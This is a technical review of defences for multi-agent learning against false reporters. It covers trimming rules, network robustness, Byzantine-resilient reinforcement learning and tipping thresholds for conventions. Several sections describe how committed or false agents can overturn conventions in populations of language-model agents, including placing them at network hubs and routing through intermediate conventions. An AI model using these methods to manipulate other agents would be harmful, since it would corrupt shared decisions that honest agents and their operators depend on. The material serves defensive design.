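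Extra links along the ring help the network tolerate false reporters. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) studies such networks. If each agent hears the k nearest agents on each side and the ring is long, the network's robustness is at most k, because the agent at the end of a long stretch has only k neighbours outside that stretch. To meet the (2F + 1) condition for one false reporter, k must be at least 3, so each agent needs at least six neighbours.

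Three neighbours per agent are too few for trimming in any large network. A network of 100 such agents always contains two separate loops, and each agent on a loop has two neighbours on it and only one outside, so the network is only 1-robust. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) compares trimming on networks like these with a rule that permanently pulls each agent towards its starting value, and the second rule performed better. Agents using it don't agree exactly, but the error has a known limit even on a network too sparse for trimming.

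A robust network doesn't need all possible links, though. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an r-robust network stays r-robust if each newcomer listens to at least r existing agents, whichever ones they are. Suppose a designer starts with five agents that all hear each other, which is a 3-robust network, and adds 95 more with three two-way links each. The network then has 295 of 4,950 possible links, or 6%, and tolerates one false reporter among each honest agent's neighbours. To tolerate ten in a network of the same size, the designer can start with 41 agents that all hear each other and give each newcomer 21 links, for a total of 2,059 links, or 42%. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) looks for designs that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

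Networks that grow like this often contain a few agents with very many neighbours. If 5% of the population is false, an agent with 40 neighbours will have two false ones on average, which exceeds a limit of F = 1. LeBlanc and colleagues also analyse a version in which each agent discards up to a fixed fraction f of its neighbours' values from each end of the range, so that well-connected agents discard more. This version works if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one contains an agent with more than a fraction 2f of its neighbours outside the group.

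The positions of the false reporters can matter as much as their number. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a small 3-robust network in which one pair of false reporters can prevent agreement but another pair cannot, because no honest agent hears both members of the second pair.

When agents move, the network only has to be sufficiently robust some of the time, as long as there is a limit on how long it takes to become so again. The limit on false reporters must still hold in every round. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents, the best-connected of which was malicious, and removed about half of the links in nine rounds out of ten. The honest agents still agreed, but more slowly.

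### Checking a large network

Checking robustness directly means examining every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents. There are 28,501 such pairs with 10 agents, about 1.7 billion with 20, and about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ with 100.

Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more. Pointing to two groups that fail the test quickly proves that a network is not r-robust. No similarly short proof is known for networks that are r-robust, because it would have to rule out every pair of groups. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide the question for all networks in time polynomial in the number of agents.

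This difficulty concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. *Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2018) turns the check into an optimisation problem. For a group S, let R(S) be the largest number of outside neighbours that any member of S has. The network's robustness is then

the minimum, over all pairs of separate groups S₁ and S₂, of max(R(S₁), R(S₂)).

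Standard optimisation software can often rule out many pairs at once. It also keeps lower and upper bounds on the answer as it runs, so a designer who stops it early can safely use the lower bound. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) extends the method to (r, s)-robustness, and so to finding the largest F for which the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust.

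For networks too large even for this, simple checks can show that a proposed F is too high for the (2F + 1) guarantee. Every agent in an r-robust network has at least r neighbours, so a single agent with four neighbours limits the guarantee to F = 1. Any two clusters with few links between them also limit F. Passing these checks does not prove that a network is robust. The only certain way to avoid this problem is to make the network robust from the start, as in the growth method above.

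Randomly linked networks are usually as robust as their number of neighbours allows. Zhang and colleagues study networks in which each pair of agents has a link with probability p. As the number of agents n grows, almost all of these networks become r-robust around the same point at which every agent has at least r neighbours:

p ≈ (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n) / n.

For 1,000 agents and r = 3, which is enough for F = 1, this gives an average of about 11 neighbours per agent. The formula describes very large networks, so a designer should allow a margin. It also assumes that links form independently, whereas clustered robots share most of their neighbours with the robots next to them.

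Another safeguard has agents relay their neighbours' messages. Its condition on the network is quick to check, but Lee and Panagou prove its guarantee only for attacks on links.

### Why no method can recover the exact optimum

Even a complete network of very capable agents has a limit that no filtering rule can remove, because honest agents with private rewards can disagree, and a false reporter can imitate that disagreement perfectly.

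Suppose that five agents have private targets, and that the best answer is the average of the honest agents' targets. They behave as if their targets were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If all five are honest, the best answer is 5. But if one of them is false, the best answer is the average of the other four:

| False reporter | Best answer for the honest agents |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The agent claiming 2 | 5.75 |
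| The agent claiming 4 | 5.25 |
| The agent claiming 5 | 5 |
| The agent claiming 6 | 4.75 |
| The agent claiming 8 | 4.25 |

The messages are identical in all six cases, so any algorithm must give the same answer in each. That answer will be wrong by at least 0.75 in at least one case. More computation or more rounds of messages would not help, because a false reporter can answer every message exactly as an honest agent with its pretended target would.

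Sundaram and Gharesifard use the same argument to prove that if an algorithm always finds the exact answer when every agent is honest, a single adversary can lead it to any answer. Designers therefore have to give up some accuracy when every agent is honest to gain any protection. Gadjov and Pavel point out that the same problem affects agents looking for a Nash equilibrium, and they avoid it by letting agents observe some of the others' actions directly.

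The unavoidable error is smaller when targets have a known range and few agents are false. Suppose 100 agents claim targets between 0 and 10, up to ten of them may be false, and at least ten claim 0 and at least ten claim 10. The best answer is 1.11 higher when ten agents at 0 are false than when ten agents at 10 are false, so every algorithm risks an error of at least 0.56. If only one agent may be false, this minimum falls to 0.05. If all the honest agents have the same target and form a majority, the most common claim must be true.

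Limiting the number of false reporters among each agent's neighbours does not limit their total number in the network, so this error can be larger than the local count suggests. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that on networks where this total can be large, every algorithm may end far from the optimum. Finding the largest possible total is NP-hard.

### What trimming does guarantee

If the network is robust enough, honest agents that only average will agree on a value within the range of their starting values. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if the agents also learn from their own cost functions, with steps that shrink towards zero, they end up within the range of their individual best answers. For honest agents with targets of 2, 4, 6 and 8, that range is 2 to 8, although the best joint answer is 5. The agents will agree with each other, but the value they agree on may never settle, because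 the false reporters can keep changing how much weight each honest agent gets.

This guarantee is more useful when the honest agents' values are close together. Thermometers in the same room differ by a fraction of a degree, so any value in their range is accurate enough. Robots with different private rewards may have value estimates so far apart that the guarantee excludes very little. In the 14-agent simulation, the malicious agent drove the others outside their starting range of 0 to 1 when they did not trim. Trimming prevented this, but LeBlanc and colleagues note that the malicious agent could still have brought the others to any value in that range by holding its own value there.

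Even when nobody lies, trimming can also make a population lose a discovery that only a few of its members have made. Suppose that seven honest agents all hear each other, and that six estimate 0 and one estimates 10, perhaps because only that one has found a reward. With F = 1, the six discard the 10 in every round and stay at 0, and the seventh gradually moves to 0 as well, although the average of the starting estimates is about 1.4.

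*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) attributes the bias to information flowing only one way between some agents. When one agent discards a neighbour's value but the neighbour keeps that agent's, averaging no longer preserves the overall mean. In the example, the other agents discard the value of the agent at 10, but it keeps theirs.

### Trimming in reinforcement learning

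Trimming is simplest to apply in Q-learning, where each agent keeps a table of values and can trim each entry separately. Earlier trimmed versions of Q-learning converge to values near the optimal ones, but in general not exactly to them, because of the bias just described.

In large problems, agents replace the table with a formula with adjustable parameters, and trimming each parameter separately can fail. Figura and colleagues show this with three honest agents and one false reporter, all in range of each other. The honest agents' rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in situation 0, and each reward is 4 lower in situation 1. Each agent estimates the team's reward as a + b·s, where s is the situation, so the correct parameters are a = 2 and b = −4. The false reporter always sends a = 5 and b = −10.

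Suppose the honest estimates of a are 1, 2 and 3, and the false reporter sends 5. Each agent discards the highest value, 5, and the lowest, 1, and averages the rest. The result is 2.5 instead of 2, so the false report raises the average even though it is discarded. The false reporter lowers b in the same way. The two errors partly cancel in situation 1, so the rewards that agents observe there do not fully correct them. In the simulation, the estimate for situation 0 rose above 3, the highest reward that any honest agent received.

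Their solution reduces each message to a single number before trimming. When an agent with a linear critic (one that estimates values as a weighted sum of features) learns from one step, it changes its parameters only in the direction of the current feature vector φ, by an amount proportional to its prediction error. All agents know φ. If agent i has parameters vⁱ and receives the parameters ṽʲ from neighbour j, it can therefore estimate the error that j must have observed:

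εⁱʲ = φ·(ṽʲ − vⁱ) / (α‖φ‖²),

where α is the learning step. It trims these estimated errors with the W-MSR rule, averages the rest, and updates its own parameters by the result.

For example, let φ = (1, 2), α = 0.1 and vⁱ = (0, 0). A neighbour that sends (0.3, 0.6) appears to have observed an error of 3. A false reporter that sends (50, −25) appears to have observed an error of 0, because its vector is at right angles to φ. A false reporter can send any vector, but only the error estimated from it matters, and trimming limits that error. The estimate is exact only if the two agents had the same parameters before the step, so it becomes more accurate as they approach agreement.

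This also means that the number of honest agents needed does not grow with the number of parameters. A (2F + 1)-robust network is enough. Methods that completely remove the influence of false vectors need honest agents in proportion to the number of false agents times the number of parameters, which is impractical with thousands of parameters.

Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates agree and end in a limited region around the correct values. The region is larger when the agents' rewards differ more. When all honest agents receive the same reward, the region shrinks to a single point, so false messages do no lasting harm to the estimates. The honest agents' policies end near a local optimum for their team. These results are for linear critics, and the policy result also assumes that the false reporters' policies eventually settle. The optimum takes the false reporters'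 actions in the environment as given, so trimming does not undo the harm those actions cause.

The experiments use a version with neural networks, which the proofs don't cover. Five agents again had to reach their own target squares on a 6×6 grid, this time over 10,000 episodes and five random seeds. Each scenario ran once without trimming and once with F = 1:

| Scenario | Honest agents without trimming | Honest agents with F = 1 |
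|---|---|---|
| All agents honest | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| One agent sends its estimates but ignores the others' | Maximise that agent's reward | Succeed |
| One agent always sends the same parameters | Perform poorly | Succeed |
| One agent trains a critic to minimise the others' rewards | Learn to lower their own rewards | Near-optimal |

The last scenario is the most demanding because the adversary knew the whole problem and designed its estimates to do harm. The first scenario indicates that trimming need not worsen performance much, at least in a small team whose members have similar tasks.

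Still, the tests favour the method in several ways. F was always at least the true number of false reporters, and no attacker told different neighbours different things. Even a complete network of five agents can tolerate only one Byzantine agent, so the results cannot show how performance changes as the number of Byzantine agents rises. The neural-network version uses the single-number method only for the last layer and trims the parameters of the earlier layers one by one, so an attacker that targets the earlier layers might still exploit the weakness shown in the three-agent example.

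## Estimating how many committed agents overturn a convention

Trimming protects numbers that agents average, but a convention is a choice between separate alternatives. Robots that always meet in the north-east corner cannot average it with the south-west corner, and each does best to go where most of the others go. When agents average without trimming, one committed agent, which never gives way, is eventually enough to shift the rest. A few committed agents have almost no effect on a population that follows a convention, but once their share passes the tipping threshold, the whole population changes over.

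### The simplest threshold

Suppose that two agents who meet both earn a if they follow the old convention, both earn b if they follow the new one, and earn nothing if they differ. Each agent meets the others at random, and a share p of those it meets follow the new convention. On average, it earns (1 − p)a per meeting with the old convention and pb with the new one. The new convention is at least as good when

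pb ≥ (1 − p)a, which means p ≥ a/(a + b).

At first, only the committed agents follow the new convention, so a/(a + b) is also the share of committed agents needed to overturn the old one. This threshold is one half if both conventions have the same payoff, one quarter if the new one's payoff is three times the old one's, and two thirds if it is half the old one's. The last case explains why the poorer corner in the meeting game needed 167 of the 250 agents. No honest agent gains by switching until the committed share passes the threshold, at which point they all do.

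A penalty for failing to coordinate moves the threshold towards one half. If both agents lose c in each mismatch, the same calculation gives a threshold of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If the new convention's payoff is three times the old one's and the penalty equals the old payoff, the threshold rises from one quarter to one third.

### How memory and chance lower the threshold

The formula assumes that every agent knows the current share p exactly. An agent that knows only its own recent encounters has to estimate p, and will sometimes be wrong by chance. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) models such agents. Two agents meet at random, and one speaks while the other listens. An ordinary speaker uses the convention it has heard most often in its last M turns as a listener, while a committed agent always uses the new one.

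Let c be the share of committed agents and x the share of the others who currently use the new convention. A listener then hears the new convention with probability

s = c + (1 − c)x.

If agents remember four encounters and break ties at random, each uses the new convention with probability 3s² − 2s³. The population is steady when x equals this probability. With 10% committed agents, it can settle at x = 7.4%, because a few agents always happen to have heard the new convention more often than the old one. These agents spread the new convention until their memories change and they go back to the old one. Above c = 1/9, or 11.1%, the new convention spreads faster than agents go back, and the only steady state left is the one in which everyone has switched.

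The same calculation for longer memories agrees closely with the simulations in the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018):

| Encounters remembered | Threshold by calculation | Threshold in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1% | Over 10% |
| 12 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 100 | About 39% | About 40% |

A longer memory gives agents a more accurate estimate of what most others do, so the threshold approaches the simple formula's value of one half. The threshold also depends on payoffs. In the simulations with a memory of 12, a committed share below 10% was enough when the new convention had twice the payoff of the old one, whereas the simple formula gives one third.

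These thresholds also depend on how long the agents interact. In the simulations, agents averaged 1,000 interactions each. After only 20 each, even 50% committed agents had not yet converted everyone in a population of 1,000. In this model, a committed group of any size would eventually succeed, because the population can leave every state except the one in which everyone follows the committed agents. Below the threshold, however, this would take extremely long.

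Over such long periods, chance can overturn a convention even without committed agents. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies populations in which agents occasionally change their behaviour at random. With two possible conventions, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant one, which is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to follow either. In the game above, this is the convention with the higher payoff. The result assumes that random changes are equally likely whichever convention is established.

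### How local contact changes the threshold

If agents deal only with their neighbours, each compares a/(a + b) with the share of its own neighbours who follow the new convention. Suppose 100 robots form a ring, each dealing only with the two robots next to it, and the new convention has a slightly higher payoff than the old one, so that a/(a + b) is just under one half. A single committed robot is half the neighbourhood of each robot beside it, so both of those switch, then the next two do, and eventually all 100 follow the new convention. If every robot dealt with every other, overturning the old convention would take almost 50 committed robots.

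A new convention can also stop spreading when agents interact only with their neighbours. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, describe a network of 17 agents in which the new convention has a payoff of 3 and the old one 2, so an agent switches once at least two fifths of its neighbours have switched. Two initial adopters convert five others, but the spread stops at two groups whose members each have at least two thirds of their neighbours inside their own group. Raising the new convention's payoff from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to one third, and every agent switches.

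Easley and Kleinberg prove that, if q is the threshold, the new convention reaches everyone unless the rest of the network contains a tight group, meaning one in which every agent has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. Such groups can therefore keep a bad convention from spreading, although they can also keep agents that trim from agreeing on the right value.

Committed agents that move can get past this obstacle. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulate agents on grids and on rings with a few long-distance links. Ordinary agents follow whatever most of their neighbours have recently done, while committed agents can swap places with a neighbour. When committed agents stayed put, the threshold was about 25%. Even slight movement lowered it about tenfold, and with enough time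 the new convention took over in most settings. Only the committed agents moved in these simulations, so the figures don't apply directly to a population of robots that all move. But they indicate that an estimate based on a snapshot of the network may be far higher than the number of committed agents actually needed.

### The naming game in human groups

Researchers usually study conventions with the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name for an object without a central authority. In its classical form, each agent keeps a list of possible names. Two agents meet at random, and one says a name from its list. If the listener also has that name, both delete all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. An agent that knows only the old name therefore switches completely after hearing the new one twice in a row. This helps explain why, in simulations of the classical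 game, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention is only about 10%.

Centola and colleagues tested a version of the game with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants were paired at random and both typed a name for the same pictured face. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was. Once a group had settled on a name, members working for the researchers began using the same alternative in every round.

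The new name failed in the five groups where these committed members made up at most 21%, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using it at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted it. Between 72% and 100% of participants adopted it before the experiment ended when committed members made up 25% to 27%. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed member made the difference between failure and success.

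Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 25% using memory lengths estimated from an earlier experiment, so the result is good evidence for the model as well as for the number. But ten groups are a small sample, none had a committed share between 21% and 25%, and they stress that 25% is not a universal value. The simple formula gives 50% for this game because players earn the same reward for agreeing on either name. People switched at about half that share because they judged by roughly their last dozen encounters.

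### Why language models give such different thresholds

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the naming game with populations of 24 or 48 language-model agents. Before each choice, an agent received the rules, its score and a record of its last few encounters, usually five. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. After the whole population had settled on one of two names, the experimenters introduced committed agents that always used the other.

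The threshold for overturning a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population. One committed agent was enough in a population of 48 agents running Llama-3-70B-Instruct, while 16 were needed in a population of 24 running Llama-2-70b-Chat. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct sometimes abandoned one of the two names without any committed agents.

The two names in each test earned the same reward, so the differences come from how the models respond to their memories. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a name strong if a population with no history tends to settle on it, and they call the other name weak. This preference can arise even when each agent's first choice is unbiased. For example, Llama-3.1 agents at first chose Q and M almost equally often. After one particular pair of failed encounters, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the two letters swapped,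 it chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated encounters turned this asymmetry into a strong preference in the whole population.

Critics have objected that these language models may only be reproducing experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups developed preferences that individual agents lacked, and that small committed groups overturned conventions. Still, both effects might depend on how the models respond to familiar words.

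In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve other models and found that they formed conventions largely because they favoured the same names. When each agent saw the possible names in a different order, seven of eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to reach agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order. For a defender, the direction of a shared preference matters more than its source, because the direction determines which convention is easy to overturn and which is hard.

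### How much the position of committed agents matters

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other, so all positions were equivalent. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested populations in which each agent meets only its neighbours. Their tipping tests used 10,000 agents, too many to query a language model for every choice, so they used policies that earlier work had extracted from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each policy gives the probability of choosing either word for every possible memory of up to five encounters. There are only 1,365 such memories, so a simulation can look up the probabilities in a table.

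The agents chose between two words, such as "he" and "she" or "tall" and "short", and the researchers tested eleven pairs in both directions. They started with all agents agreed on one word, then replaced some with committed agents. They ran 200 simulations for each share of committed agents and defined the threshold as the smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

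On the most uneven network, agents had between 4 and 100 links, with an average of 8.6. The median threshold was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs (the agents with the most links), 16% when they were at random positions, and 35% when they had the fewest links. In a population of 10,000, these thresholds are about 260, 1,600 and 3,490 committed agents. The three placements ranked in the same order in every condition tested, both on this network and on a second one with much more equal numbers of links.

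The main reason is that hubs take part in more encounters. The simulations chose a link at random for each encounter, so an agent with ten times as many links spoke ten times as often. The most connected 2.5% of agents on the uneven network have about 55 links each, which means that they speak about 2.5% × 55/8.6 = 16% of all the words. Calculating this share for the other positions gives nearly the same result:

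| Position of committed agents | Uneven network: share of agents | Share of words spoken | More even network: share of agents | Share of words spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | About 16% | 6.4% | About 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | About 17% | 15.4% | About 13% |

The shares of agents are measured medians, and the shares of words are approximations based on the distribution of links. On each network, committed agents overturned the typical convention once they spoke a certain share of the words, regardless of their positions in the network. A defender can therefore get a better estimate from the share of communication that false reporters might supply than from the number of false reporters.

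Thresholds differ greatly between models and between word pairs, which these medians don't show. The next table gives the median threshold for randomly placed committed agents. Here the strong word is the one that wins when any agent can meet any other.

| Model | Word that the committed agents must overturn | Four links each | Uneven network | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Strong | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
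| Llama 3.1 | Weak | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ-32B's weak words, conventions were easiest to overturn when each agent had only four links. A test in which any two agents can meet would therefore overstate how well these populations resist committed agents on a sparse network, by a factor of three for QwQ-32B's weak words. Llama's strong words followed the opposite pattern, so the same test would understate their resistance.

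The table also omits the cases in which the established convention collapsed without any committed agents. This happened only with Llama, when the population initially agreed on "her" rather than "his" or on "short" rather than "tall". At the other extreme, 27 conditions required at least 95% committed agents.

The network's structure alone sometimes changed which word won. When 10,000 GPT-4o agents could all meet each other, they always settled on "she" rather than "he", but when each was linked to only four others, they settled on "he" in 95% of runs. A defender needs to know which convention an honest population would reach on the same network before attributing an unexpected one to false reporters.

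### Why one threshold is not enough

A population can resist one alternative convention but readily adopt another. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the threshold in both directions for every pair in a set of eight emotion words, and repeated the tests with colours, shapes and letters. It used four language models and a mathematical model of very large populations in which any two agents can meet.

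For one pair of words tested with a DeepSeek model, 3% committed agents were enough to replace the first word with the second, but the reverse took over 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. For a third, the population switched in one direction without any committed agents, and no number of them could reverse the switch. For some pairs, a Llama population had no stable convention once it included a few committed agents, so the attack produced lasting disorder instead of a new agreement.

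The threshold also depends on population size. In small populations it varied considerably from run to run, and it could rise or fall as the population grew before levelling off. A test with 24 agents may therefore give the wrong threshold for 10,000, even with the same model, words and pattern of contact.

Changing a convention directly does not always take the fewest committed agents. Flint and colleagues found that passing through an intermediate convention can reduce the number required, and can make possible a change that no committed group could achieve directly. Only fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate convention required fewer committed agents in total than the direct change. But a third option can also lower the threshold even if no committed agent promotes it. A threshold measured with two options is therefore not a safe lower limit for agents that can choose among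 several.

### From committed agents to false reporters

A committed agent never changes its convention, but its messages match its actions. In the naming game, the message is the action, so an honest agent that meets a committed one gets accurate information about what it does. A false reporter, by contrast, can claim to follow a convention it doesn't follow, exaggerate how many others follow it, or misstate the convention's payoff. If two conventions have equal payoffs but honest agents believe that the new one's payoff is three times as large, the threshold given by the simple formula is one quarter instead of one half.

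False reporters can therefore succeed in smaller numbers than the experiments suggest, especially before a convention is established, when a policy can become a good one because enough agents copy it. But agents that judge only by their own encounters can ignore claims about payoffs and popularity, so a false reporter can influence them only by behaving like a committed agent.

The experiments also differ from multi-agent reinforcement learning in how agents adapt. The language models never changed, and each agent's behaviour depended only on its last three to five encounters. A learning agent that moves its estimate a fraction α towards each new observation has a much longer memory. Its estimate is about as noisy as an average of the last 2/α observations, or about 200 observations when α = 0.01. A memory of that length would put the threshold above 40% in the model that Centola and colleagues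 use. This is only a rough guide, because learning agents also try actions at random, which makes an established convention easier to overturn.

Most measurements concern arbitrary words with equal payoffs, whereas conventions such as meeting places or traffic rules can differ in how well they work. The formula a/(a + b) gives a first correction for unequal payoffs, but it leaves out memory, the network and any preference that the agents share. The language models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and every population used a single model. Thresholds differ so much between models that a defender cannot assume a measured threshold still holds after replacing the model or mixing it with others.

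## Choosing safeguards against false reports

Trimming compares reports only with one another, so it needs many honest neighbours and can still leave an error. Agents can often do better if they can check a report against their own rewards, their sensor readings, the radio signal that carried the message, or another copy of the message. A designer should therefore start by working out which of these checks the agents can make.

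### When agents can check scores

The range check rejects scores above the highest possible score, which is 10 in the meeting game. It does not slow learning and works against any number of false reporters, but each of them can still claim 10.

A tighter limit gives more protection against false reports but slows learning. With nine honest scores of 5, one false report of 10 and a temperature of 1, the chance of copying the false policy falls from 94% to 45% if an agent treats any score more than 2 points above its own as 2 points above. But the agent can't tell a false 10 from a true one, so an honest agent that has found a policy worth 10 also persuades only about half as many others in the first round.

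Testing a policy before adopting it is more reliable. The agent measures what the policy earns over a trial period and adopts it only if the result beats the agent's own last score. On the 8×8 grid, scoring takes 100 steps, after a walk of up to 14 steps to a corner. The score should exclude the walk. Otherwise, after a 14-step walk, discounting would reduce the score to 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, of its value, so a policy that should score 10 would score only 2.3. The trial lengthens an iteration from 600 steps to as many as 714, so 200 iterations can take as long as 238 would without it.

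No number of inflated scores can make an agent adopt a policy that fails its trial, but false reporters can still waste the trials. Near temperature zero, an agent always tests the policy with the highest claim, so a false reporter that claims 10 in every iteration uses up every trial and leaves its neighbours to learn alone again. The neighbours can prevent this by banning senders whose policies have failed before. Ten false reporters can then waste at most ten of each neighbour's trials in a run of 200 iterations, provided they can't return under new names. The ban should expire after a while, because an honest agent's policy can also fail a trial by bad luck.

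In a coordination game, the reward an agent earns in a trial depends on what the other agents are doing as well as on the policy it is testing. A population that has settled in a good corner is still safe, because even if all 250 agents test the half-reward corner at the same moment, each earns half of what it earned before and goes back. But the poorer corner easily passes a trial by agents that have not yet settled. Trials reject only policies that are worse than the agent's current one, and early in training very few are.

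More random adoption needs no trials. If claims can exceed honest scores by at most 10 points, the copying rule gives one false claim the weight of at most exp(10/τ) honest agents at temperature τ. The same temperature also weakens the preference for policies that really are better:

| Temperature | Largest weight of one false claim, in honest agents | Weight of a policy that is truly 2 points better |
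|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

At temperature 10, five false reporters among 100 agents in range of each other get their policies adopted at most 13% of the time. But at that temperature, agents copy a clearly better policy only 1.2 times as often as an ordinary one, so they gain little from communicating.

Ignoring most messages at random may be a better trade-off. In Benjamin and Abate's experiments, learning hardly suffered when 90% of links failed. An agent that reads only one message in ten hears from a given false reporter about once every ten iterations, which is roughly how long it needs to unlearn a copied action through its own updates. The agent is still unprotected whenever it reads a false message, so this safeguard works best together with a range check and a trial.

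### When agents can see some of the others

Agents that can see some of the others' actions can correct a false report instead of just limiting its effect. Gadjov and Pavel add an observation network, which shows who can directly see whose actions. Drones, for example, can measure the positions of nearby drones and need messages only for distant ones. The method assumes that observations are always correct and that nobody can tamper with them.

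Let D be the largest number of false reporters among any honest agent's neighbours. The agents exchange lists of estimates and adjust their own actions as they do without the observation network, but each honest agent now fills in its list as follows:

1. For every agent it can see, it enters the action it observes and ignores the messages.
2. For every agent it cannot see, it trims the reported values with F = D and averages the rest.

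In the two-firm market, firm 2 would see that firm 1 produces 5, not the 8 it reports. Firm 2 would then raise its output, and both firms would end up producing 4, as they do when both report truthfully.

The method places two conditions on the network. First, each honest agent needs at least 2D + 1 neighbours that send it messages, so that the honest ones outnumber the false ones. A second condition is needed because an agent can have enough neighbours and still depend on a single false agent for information about another. In Gadjov and Pavel's example with seven agents, agents 1, 2 and 3 each have enough neighbours but can learn about agent 7 only through agent 4. If agent 4 is false, they never find out what agent 7 is doing.

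The other condition, (2D + 1)-information robustness, rules this out. It applies to every group that includes an agent and everyone who can see that agent. Unless the group is the whole population, someone outside it must hear from at least 2D + 1 of its members. True information about the agent can then spread outward from its eyewitnesses, even though each listener discards up to 2D messages. Every agent therefore needs at least 2D + 1 eyewitnesses, counting itself, unless everyone can see it.

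This condition resembles the r-robustness that trimming requires, but it is much easier to check. For each agent, a designer lists its eyewitnesses, adds anyone who hears from at least 2D + 1 agents on the list, and repeats this until nobody else qualifies. If the list ends up including everyone, the condition holds for that agent. A population of 100 needs only 100 such lists. In a long line of drones where each sees and hears the k nearest on either side, the next drone to join the list hears from k drones already on it, so k must be at least 2D + 1. Tolerating one false reporter among each drone's neighbours therefore requires at least three neighbours on each side.

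If both conditions hold and each agent learns in small enough steps, every agent's list converges to the true Nash equilibrium. This result is stronger than trimming alone can give, because the agents need to know only a false reporter's action, not its goals. The false reporter can still pretend to have different goals, but the others now respond to its real action. The proof also requires a strongly monotone game, so it doesn't cover the meeting game.

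The guarantee depends on a strong assumption about false reporters. They may send any message, but they must choose their own actions as honest agents do, taking small steps that lower their true cost, and they must base those steps on truthful information. Gadjov and Pavel argue that a self-interested liar would want to act this way. To get truthful information, it might join other liars in a coalition or use the same filter against them.

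The argument is convincing for a greedy firm but not for a saboteur. A hostile drone might fly to a position that suits nobody. The other drones would see it there and respond correctly, but the result would not be the equilibrium of the original game. Gadjov and Pavel say their assumption also covers an agent that has no costs of its own and only wants to disrupt the system. But such an agent would violate another of the paper's conditions, since a game can't be strongly monotone if one player is indifferent to its own action. They suggest relaxing the assumption about false reporters as a possible next step.

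Another weakness is that the theorem guarantees convergence only for very small steps. With ten agents, averaging weights of at least 0.1, and both μ and L equal to 1, the step must be smaller than about 2 × 10⁻²⁸, which is too small for learning to finish in practice. According to the paper, this bound assumes the worst possible sequence of discarded messages. The paper's simulation used a much larger step of 1/40.

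In that simulation, 96 robots arranged themselves in a formation, and the distance to the equilibrium shrank despite the false reporters. The false reporters only added random noise with an average of zero to their messages, which is easy to withstand because the errors tend to cancel out. A consistent lie in one direction would have been a better test. Every robot also had to send estimates of all 96 positions to every neighbour, or 192 numbers per message, so messages get longer as the population grows.

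### When signals reveal whom to trust

An agent can sometimes judge the sender without checking the message. In *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that each message arrives with a trust value between 0 and 1, which the receiver derives from physical evidence such as characteristics of the wireless signal. A single value can be misleading, but on average the values are above ½ for honest senders and below ½ for malicious ones.

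The receiver keeps a running total for each neighbour, adding each new trust value minus ½. If the total is zero or higher, the receiver trusts the neighbour and includes its messages in the average. If the total is negative, the receiver leaves those messages out but keeps collecting trust values, so a wrongly excluded neighbour can return.

If the average trust value differs from ½ by E, the chance of a wrong classification after n observations is at most exp(−2E²n). The table shows how many observations bring this bound down to 1%, for a single pair of neighbours and for 1,000 pairs at once:

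| Distance of the average from ½ (E) | One pair | All of 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 231 | 576 |
| 0.01 | 23,026 | 57,565 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

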